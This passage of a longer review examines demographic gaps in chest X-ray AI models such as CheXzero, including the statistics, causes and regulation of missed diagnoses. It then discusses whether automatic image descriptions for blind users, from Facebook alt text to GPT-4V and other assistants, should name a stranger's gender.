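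Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. The paper gives a confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points for multiple nodules, but there were only 102 examples. If half were women, the usual margin of error would be roughly 15 points either way. Small gaps are even less certain. If 100 women and 100 men had a finding, and the true miss rate was 25% for both, chance alone would produce a gap above 5 points about 40% of the time. The count of 31 findings therefore overstates the number of real sex gaps. The age gaps are too large and too common for chance to be the main explanation.

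### The comparison with radiologists

Three board-certified radiologists had read the 666 X-rays in CheXpert's test set, so Yang and colleagues could compare the radiologists' errors with CheXzero's on the same patients. The comparison focused on three findings: pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), lung opacity and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart).

CheXzero did about as well as the radiologists overall, or better. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it, was between 0.917 and 0.938, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But its gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race were wider than the radiologists' average gaps for all three findings, especially between white men and Black women.

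The result for Black women is based on very few patients. About 5% of CheXpert's images are of Black patients, so the test set probably contains about 36 such images, perhaps half of them of women. Only the images with the finding count towards the miss rate. The paper reports extremely small p-values, but these probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, which cannot make up for a shortage of patients. Averaging three radiologists' answers also reduces some chance differences between groups, whereas CheXzero gives only one set of answers.

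Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional image-only model trained on disease labels. On MIMIC, the two were about equally accurate at identifying X-rays with no finding, and CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups. On the other four collections, the conventional model generally had smaller gaps. Learning from reports therefore doesn't prevent gaps, but it doesn't clearly widen them either.

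### Sex and race in the embeddings

To test what CheXzero's embeddings encode about patients, Yang and colleagues took 480 X-rays from MIMIC, balanced by sex, age and race. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its image embeddings. The classifier identified women with an AUC of 0.92, adults aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three other radiologists, each with more than ten years of chest imaging experience, judged the same X-rays. They identified sex fairly well, age much less accurately and race barely better than chance.

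The comparison was uneven because the classifier had learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task. But the basic finding is well supported, since *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) found that other models could detect race from X-rays very accurately. Body-mass index did not explain this, as a model predicting race from body-mass index alone had an AUC of 0.55.

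*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model such as CheXzero can encode race without using it to detect disease. For example, if an embedding has two entries, a disease detector might add them together, while a race classifier subtracts the second from the first.

| Patient | Embedding | Sum (disease score) | Difference (race score) |
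|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, Black | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Sick, white | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| Healthy, Black | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, white | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The race classifier is always right, yet race has no effect on the disease score. Both tasks use the same two numbers but combine them differently.

Glocker and colleagues showed that this problem affects such tests in practice. They took a network trained only on ordinary photographs and fitted a new final layer to its output. It identified Black patients in CheXpert with an AUC of 0.78, the same as CheXzero's in MIMIC. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67. Any reasonably detailed representation of an X-ray seems to preserve some information about race, so being able to recover it is weak evidence of how a model detects disease.

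Other evidence makes it more plausible that models use some demographic information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of image-only models with different settings. Models whose internal features revealed more about age also had larger age gaps in wrong "no finding" labels, with a correlation of 0.82. For race and pleural effusion, the correlation was 0.71. These correlations don't establish causation, but they would be expected if models used demographic features as shortcuts. CheXzero-style models may carry a greater risk, since *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that a general-purpose X-ray model separated patients by sex and race more strongly than a conventional one.

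### Are the gaps a sign of bias?

The dispute over underdiagnosis began with image-only models. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports on models trained on three collections totalling 707,626 X-rays. In one collection, MIMIC, the model wrongly cleared sick patients more often if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that the study could not distinguish a biased model from biased or uneven data. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) raises a related objection.

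One concern was the accuracy of the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. In CheXpert, the software's "no finding" labels agreed only moderately with radiologists' own, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If physicians had also missed more disease in some groups, the patients they missed would count as healthy in the test. A model that copied the physicians' mistakes would then appear more accurate than one that detected the disease.

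This is a serious problem for measuring bias, but it doesn't easily explain the observed pattern. A fair model tested on such labels would seem to find too much disease in underserved groups, whereas these models found too little. If physicians did miss more disease in these groups, the true gaps could be larger than measured.

Disease rates and the cut-off are a better explanation. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 have no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for younger women. A model trained on these X-rays may learn to give younger patients higher "no finding" scores. With one cut-off for everyone, it will then clear a larger share of younger patients, both healthy and sick.

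Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had pointed out that groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, whereas noisy predictions should increase both. Yang and colleagues found the same inverse relation for CheXzero. This is good evidence against simple noise, but a badly placed cut-off would also produce it. In the invented example, a lower cut-off for women would catch some of the eight missed patients but also cause more false alarms.

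Sourget and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They compared groups by measures that do not depend on a cut-off, such as AUC, and found clear differences by age but smaller ones by sex and race. A model can therefore rank patients about equally well in each group and still miss more disease in one of them.

Glocker and colleagues tested the explanation directly on image-only models. They resampled the test X-rays so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and the same disease rates, and they kept a single cut-off.

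| Error | Collection | White patients, before → after | Black patients, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patient labelled "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Sick patient labelled "no finding" | MIMIC | 19% → 20% | 25% → 21% |
| Pleural effusion missed | CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 29% → 28% |
| Pleural effusion missed | MIMIC | 16% → 15% | 21% → 20% |

Resampling removed most of the racial gap in "no finding" labels but left the gap in missed effusions almost unchanged. The effusion gap is partly due to the cut-off, because Black patients also had fewer false alarms. But in CheXpert, the model was also slightly worse at telling Black patients with an effusion from those without one (AUC 0.85, compared with 0.87 for white patients).

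The 2025 study of CheXzero addresses some of these objections. It used expert labels to compare the model with radiologists on X-rays of the same patients, so different disease rates alone cannot explain why the model's gaps were wider than the radiologists'. But the study used one cut-off for every group, so a poorly placed cut-off remains a plausible cause of many of the gaps.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue against correcting the disparity with a separate cut-off for each group. Small groups have too few patients to set one accurately, and the number of cut-offs multiplies with every added attribute. Race also has unclear boundaries, and people may describe theirs differently over time. Equalizing both error rates can even require a developer to deliberately make the model worse for one group.

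A missed disease harms the patient just as much whatever its statistical cause, but the right fix depends on the cause. Adjusting cut-offs or reweighting the training data may correct for different disease rates between groups. However, if physicians systematically missed disease in one group, experts need to relabel the X-rays.

### Adding sex and race to the text

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce CheXzero's gaps through the text, with sentences such as "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. One difficulty is that words for a group may not match how the group differs in X-rays. Sentences such as "The patient's gender is female" identified patients' sex, age and race less accurately than the classifier trained on the embeddings did. In *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision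 Language Models*, Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025) built biases into training data and tried to detect them with a method that explains a model's decisions in words. The method missed hidden sex bias, probably because images and text represent sex differently.

A doctor using a chat assistant may mention a patient's sex and race as part of the medical history. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested whether this changes the diagnosis. They took 286 published quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, covering many kinds of scan, and wrote eight versions of each history, varying only the patient's race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white) and sex (male or female). Because the images did not change, any consistent difference in diagnosis had to come from the text.

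GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received each history in two forms, once with the images and once with a written description of what they showed. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and repeated every test three times:

286 cases × 8 versions × 3 models × 2 forms × 3 prompts × 3 repeats = 123,552 responses

The models were far more accurate with the written descriptions than with the images. GPT-5 was right in about 81% of cases with the descriptions and 50% with the images, and the other two models were right in about 55% and 25%. Accuracy differed much less between demographic versions. In one of the largest differences, Gemini with images and the basic prompt was right in 28.9% of cases when the patient was a Hispanic woman and 25.4% when she was white.

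Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased and that asking them to reason step by step may help. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

| Prompt | Comparisons | Significant differences | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a diagnosis | 96 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Repeat ten times and reconcile the answers | 96 | 4 | 4.8 |
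| Reason step by step | 96 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Total | 288 | 14 | 14.4 |

The total is almost exactly what chance would produce if sex and race had no effect. The step-by-step prompt looks better than the basic one, but the comparisons overlap, so significant results tend to come in clusters. For example, if the score for Black women is low by chance, it affects their comparison with each of the other three groups and with Black men. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons and acknowledge the study may overestimate bias.

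The results therefore don't establish that the models are biased or that a prompt fixes bias, but they don't rule out small biases either. The quiz required a specific diagnosis, so it didn't measure how often the models would declare a sick patient healthy. Some differences could be medically justified, since certain diseases are more common in one sex or ethnic group. The quiz also had no version that omitted sex and race, which would have shown whether mentioning them helped or hurt.

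### Does fine-tuning remove the gaps?

Hospitals and developers often adapt a ready-made model to their own data. Evidence that demographic gaps remain afterwards comes mainly from *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, by Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025). They selected 1,200 X-rays from the NIH collection, 200 for each of six diseases, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and of patients under and over 60. They then fine-tuned ordinary CLIP and three medical dual encoders, MedCLIP, GLoRIA and BioMedCLIP.

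Fine-tuning improved accuracy in every model but widened the gaps in most of them. The accuracy of the best version of MedCLIP rose from 49.4% to 59.6%. Afterwards, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 71.1% for younger men and 52.0% for younger women. GLoRIA was an exception, as its gap in error rates between men and women fell from 2.9 percentage points to 1.4.

The test set contained only about 240 X-rays, roughly ten for each disease in each combination of sex and age group. One more missed case in a group of ten raises its miss rate by ten percentage points. The study also did not include race or CheXzero.

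Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, suggest that training on image-text pairs builds bias into a model's embeddings that later fine-tuning cannot remove. They call this a strong hypothesis, not a settled result, but they still overstate the evidence. They write in their summary that the gaps held or widened under all four fine-tuning methods. Sun and colleagues report fairness results after fine-tuning for only one of those methods, and GLoRIA's gaps shrank.

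Changing the original training may work better. *AdFair-CLIP* (Yi, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training, in which a second network tries to identify sensitive attributes from the model's features while the model learns to make them harder to identify. The paper reports that this improved both fairness and diagnostic accuracy on chest X-rays.

However, reducing a model's gaps at one hospital may not reduce them at another. In their 2024 study of image-only models, Yang and colleagues found that several remedies nearly closed the gaps on data from the original source with little loss of accuracy. But when they tested the models on data from elsewhere, the models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data for five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute. Models with less demographic information in their features were often the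 fairest in new settings, which gives developers some reason to remove that information even if they cannot prove that a model uses it.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI medical devices before companies can sell them. According to a 2025 review cited by Mehda and colleagues, the agency did not require a bias evaluation for any device it had cleared. Buyers often lack the information to evaluate bias themselves. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that, over roughly a decade, companies disclosed the demographic make-up of the training data for fewer than 30% of authorised devices.

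The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could affect health or safety or lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of August 2027, not the August 2026 date that Mehda and colleagues give for medical systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to August 2028. Under either timetable, these duties do not yet apply to such devices.

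### From tests to clinics

All the chest X-ray studies here used stored images. None followed patients whose care depended on a model, so they show a risk of harm but not how often harm occurs. The effect of a missed disease depends largely on how a hospital uses the model. If a radiologist reads every X-ray promptly anyway, the effect may be small. If the model decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, sick patients it labels healthy go to the back of the queue.

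Tests can also make a model look more useful than it would be in practice. Sourget and colleagues tested six models on X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), some of whom already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. Five of the models, including CheXzero, did better on the X-rays with a drain. They may partly detect the treatment, which is of little help to patients who still need a diagnosis.

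Performance has also dropped in real clinics. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an AI tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that caught 87% of cases in validation but only 60% to 80% in public health settings in northern India. At worst, it correctly cleared 14% of healthy patients. Lower-quality cameras were part of the reason, so the drop is not evidence of a gap between demographic groups.

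The clearest example of racial bias in a deployed medical system is a widely used algorithm outside imaging that estimates patients' health risks. Mehda and colleagues cite research by Obermeyer and others showing that it systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients in a population of millions. To find out whether X-ray models cause comparable harm, researchers would need to record which patients a model clears in routine use, check later which of them were sick, and compare how long patients in each demographic group waited for treatment.

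## Automatic image descriptions for blind people: naming a stranger's gender

Systems that describe pictures to blind people are already in everyday use. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads aloud what is on a screen. It can describe a picture only if the picture comes with alt text, a written description that people rarely add when they post pictures. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, report that only 0.1% of images posted on Twitter in 2019 appeared to have descriptions. Companies therefore generate them automatically. When a picture shows a stranger, the system has to choose between words such as "a woman" and "a person", and a blind reader usually can't check that choice against the picture.

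### Automatic alt text and visual assistants

Facebook introduced automatic alt text in 2016. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) pieced together the feature's rules from the company's research paper and public statements.

1. Thirty annotators looked through 200,000 photographs and picked three to ten prominent concepts in each.
2. Facebook took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103 of them, including all words for gender and vague adjectives such as "young". The remaining 97 included "baby", "beard" and "jewelry".
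3. For each new photograph, the model lists a concept only if it is at least about 80% confident. For a few sensitive concepts, the threshold is as high as 98%.
4. The screen reader reads out the list after the words "Image may contain".

Facebook expanded the list to 1,200 concepts in January 2021. Descriptions drawn from such a list can be accurate and still leave out what matters in a photograph. For a photograph of John F. Kennedy riding through Dallas moments before his assassination, the system produced "Ten people, car".

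Chat assistants can write full sentences instead. Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began working with OpenAI in March 2023 on an assistant called Be My AI, according to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023). The user takes a phone photo, and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes it. OpenAI reports that 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day by September 2023.

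### What the reader and the person pictured have at stake

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, transgender or non-binary. Some therefore had experience both as readers of descriptions and as people whom others often describe wrongly.

As readers, they generally wanted more detail about people's appearance than descriptions gave. Nineteen said this mattered when a conversation concerned race, gender or disability. One man had argued online with an activist who told him he was behaving like a typical man talking to a woman. He hadn't known she was a woman, which a sighted person might have gathered from her profile picture. Others wanted to know who appears in films and advertisements, or whether a new acquaintance might share their experiences.

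Many participants had reason to fear being mislabelled in pictures of themselves. Nine of the 11 transgender and non-binary participants said that being misrepresented had significantly harmed them, as did four of the 17 people of colour. Most of the misrepresentation came from other people, but some came from software. Microsoft's Seeing AI app, which guesses age and gender, described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a 35-year-old woman in some photographs and a 50-year-old man in others. Other participants treated the app's guesses as a party game.

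Bennett and colleagues recruited through activist groups, so their participants had probably thought more about identity and AI bias than most blind people. The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how many blind users hold each view.

### Commercial services in 2019 and 2020

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured how often commercial image services misgendered people. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, and sent them to four services. People had put the hashtags on their own posts, so the gender labels did not depend on annotators' guesses.

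| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #agender, #genderqueer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros occurred because the services had only two gender categories, so they could never be right about someone who belongs to neither. The photographs were easier to classify than many that a blind person might take, because each showed a single clear face that was at least three-quarters visible.

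Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. If trans men and trans women each made up 0.5% of the people in an app's pictures, these error rates would lower its overall accuracy only from about 98.0% to 97.8%. A confidence threshold like Facebook's might prevent some but not all errors. Clarifai classified a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket as male with 95.1% confidence, so an 80% threshold would have let the error through, while a 98% threshold would have stopped it. If a system has only two gender labels, a threshold helps a non-binary person only when it leads the system to give no answer.

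A description can also be biased without getting anyone's gender wrong. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, ran Google Cloud Vision on official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all have the same job and pose in much the same way. After adjusting for age, race and party, they found that women received about 5.3 labels for physical traits and men 1.8. Women received 3.0 labels for occupations and men 4.7.

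Most of these labels were plausible, and the bias was in which ones the service chose. It gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half the women and very few of the men, although the women were only 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. It applied "smile" to over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men, although the researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. A blind person relying on these labels would get the impression that congresswomen smile far more often than congressmen.

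Amazon's and Microsoft's services had similar biases. Microsoft's returned "kitchen" for portraits of women with no kitchen in them. This is the reverse of the error made by the captioning models, which guessed gender from the scene. Google's service also detected only 75.5% of the women in the portraits, compared with 85.8% of the men, so descriptions based on it would leave out women more often.

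### Google removes "man" and "woman"

These figures describe the services at the time. In 2020 Google stopped returning "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision and replaced them with words such as "person". Its stated reason, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API to avoid bias*, was that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance. Hanley and colleagues found that, as of April 2021, Amazon still classified faces as male or female, and Microsoft's captions sometimes named gender.

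Removing two words prevents the most direct misgendering, but the remaining labels can still reveal gender. Suppose a service labels 55% of women and 2% of men "hairstyle", roughly in line with the Congress results. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, 55 / 57, or 96%, of the people with that label would be women. A reader who noticed the pattern could infer the gender the service had withheld. The Congress data predates Google's change, so it can't show whether the pattern persisted.

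### Should a description name gender?

The main reason for naming perceived gender is equal access. Sighted people form an impression of a stranger's gender at a glance, and a description that omits it gives blind people less information. Two of Bennett and colleagues' participants argued that a sighted describer who has made an assumption should share it. Some transgender participants wanted descriptions to name their gender, because a correct label affirms who they are. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people and found that the details they wanted depended on where the image appeared, such as on a news, shopping or dating site. On social networks, they wanted to know people's gender, race and physical appearance.

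The weakness of this policy is that "a woman" presents an impression as a fact. "A person who looks like a woman" would be more accurate, and Clarifai partly did this by calling its categories "masculine" and "feminine" and its classifier "gender appearance". But hedging makes a description harder to listen to. When Facebook tried reporting its confidence in every tag, users found the information cumbersome and hard to interpret.

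Gender-neutral words avoid misgendering people. Facebook chose them because it considered gender too complex, personal and dependent on culture to read from a photograph. It also worried that a blind user who trusted a wrong tag might make an embarrassing comment about a friend's picture. Even a low error rate would affect many people, because users were uploading about 350 million images a day. If just 1% of those images showed a single adult, and the system got the gender wrong for 2% of those adults, it would misgender 70,000 people a day.

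But readers still fill in details when a description says only "a person". Several participants believed that people assume others are white, cisgender (not transgender) and nondisabled unless told otherwise. A reader may also imagine a man, the gender chat assistants tend to give when forced to guess. Sometimes gender is the point of the picture. One participant imagined posting a photograph to show that they were trans, which a gender-neutral description would hide.

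Describing visible features is a compromise between these policies, and 24 of the 25 participants preferred it when the describer doesn't know how the person identifies. Scheuerman's team likewise urged companies to replace gender classification with labels such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). An example in the staff guidelines of the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York describes two people of unknown gender by mentioning a halter top, a bare shoulder and long hair, and calls each of them "the person". This approach leaves the people pictured the right to define themselves and lets blind readers draw their own conclusions in private, as sighted people do.

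Hanley and colleagues find this policy attractive but raise three objections.

- The company still decides which features to mention. Sighted people use many subtle cues, whereas a model is likely to report a few obvious ones.
- A short description gives each detail too much weight. A reader may take "person, red nail polish" to mean a woman, and adding "guitar" to "person, long hair" may change the guess.
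- No clean line separates what anyone can see from social categories. People notice skin tone or the shape of someone's eyes partly because society uses them to sort people.

The Congress study adds a practical difficulty, because a policy of describing features will repeat a model's bias if the model mentions hair mainly when it belongs to a woman. A developer would need to check that the system mentions the same features at similar rates for everyone who has them. Choosing relevant features is also hard. WritersMosaic's *A man in a hat* reports that Microsoft Word described a film still of a cowboy pointing a pistol at the viewer as "a person with a mustache", which avoids assuming gender but omits the pistol.

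Better accuracy would not settle the choice between the policies. Hanley and colleagues use the example of a wheelchair, which a model can recognise reliably and which is fairly easy to define. Mentioning it may be essential when describing one picture but draw unwanted attention to someone's disability in another. The same applies to gender, and a fixed rule can't account for why someone posted a picture or who is reading the description.

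### Asking the person

Much of the dilemma disappears when the describer can find out how someone identifies. Participants in Bennett and colleagues' study always wanted descriptions to use the words they use for themselves, and they accepted the gender on a social media profile as a substitute for asking. Twenty-four of the 25 also thought automatic descriptions could be ethical only if people could control how the system describes them, including by opting out.

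Facebook had a partial version of this by early 2021, when its alt text could name people who had agreed to face recognition. A blind user who hears a friend's name may not need to be told the friend's gender. But this approach does little for pictures of strangers, and Hanley and colleagues warn that it could pressure people into accepting face recognition to avoid a wrong description. Profile information also needs privacy controls, since some participants had told only certain people about their gender.

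Participants disagreed most about whether companies should release automatic descriptions of race, gender and disability. Six favoured releasing them and improving them later. Nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with the risks, and ten doubted that AI was suitable for the task. Those in favour had a strong practical argument, because most pictures would otherwise have no description. Some of those who wanted to wait replied that releasing a tool with known harms would imply that disabled people deserve lower ethical standards.

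### The limits on GPT-4V

OpenAI faced this choice during the Be My Eyes trial. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, citing the New York Times, reports that testers at first received detailed descriptions of people. OpenAI then disabled these descriptions and blurred the faces. Be My Eyes told users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* that it had to respect privacy and regulation, but was also representing their wish to know as much as possible about the world, "including faces".

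The system card describes narrower limits for the released model. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people, judge sensitive traits such as age and race, or draw conclusions the picture doesn't support. OpenAI called its refusal of unsupported conclusions "a conservative approach" and hoped to let the model answer more questions about people in low-risk situations.

OpenAI did not include gender in its examples of sensitive traits. It listed as open questions whether models should infer gender from images and whether visually impaired people should get special consideration. There is a good case for an exception for blind users, because a refusal denies them information that sighted users can get by looking at the picture on the screen. But the stranger in the photograph faces the same risk of being mislabeled whoever asks, and blind users are the least able to correct the model's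 unchecked guesses.

### What assistants wrote about fashion photographs

*Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala, 2025) tested which policy three assistants followed in practice. The researchers showed each assistant 50 fashion photographs, 25 from a collection's "men" category and 25 from its "women" category, and asked in Spanish for a description of the person shown. Each assistant described every picture twice, in separate chats. The researchers counted a picture as gendered if either description named a gender.

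| Assistant | Gender matched the category | Gender did not match | No gender named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Grok | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Copilot | 44% | 6% | 50% |

Copilot was more neutral than the table suggests. Given the same prompt as the other systems, it consistently left gender out, so the researchers changed its prompt to ask about "the man or woman" in the picture. Even then, it named no gender for half the pictures. The change also shows that a neutral policy may not hold when a user mentions gender in the question.

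The published percentages imply that Copilot named a gender in only one of its two descriptions for six of the 50 pictures. GPT-4o did so for three and Grok for one. The study tested 2025 versions of these assistants, and newer ones may behave differently.

GPT-4o and Grok rarely made a mistake, but few of the test pictures were likely to cause one. The person's appearance fitted the stereotype for the category in 43 pictures and went against it in only four. Both assistants left gender out for two of the 43 and three of the four. They may therefore use "person" mainly when the visual cues conflict, but four pictures are too few to establish this.

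If they do, a blind user who hears "man" or "woman" in nearly every description could learn that "person" means someone who looks unconventional. The word would then single out the people it was meant to protect, unless the assistant also used it for everyone else.
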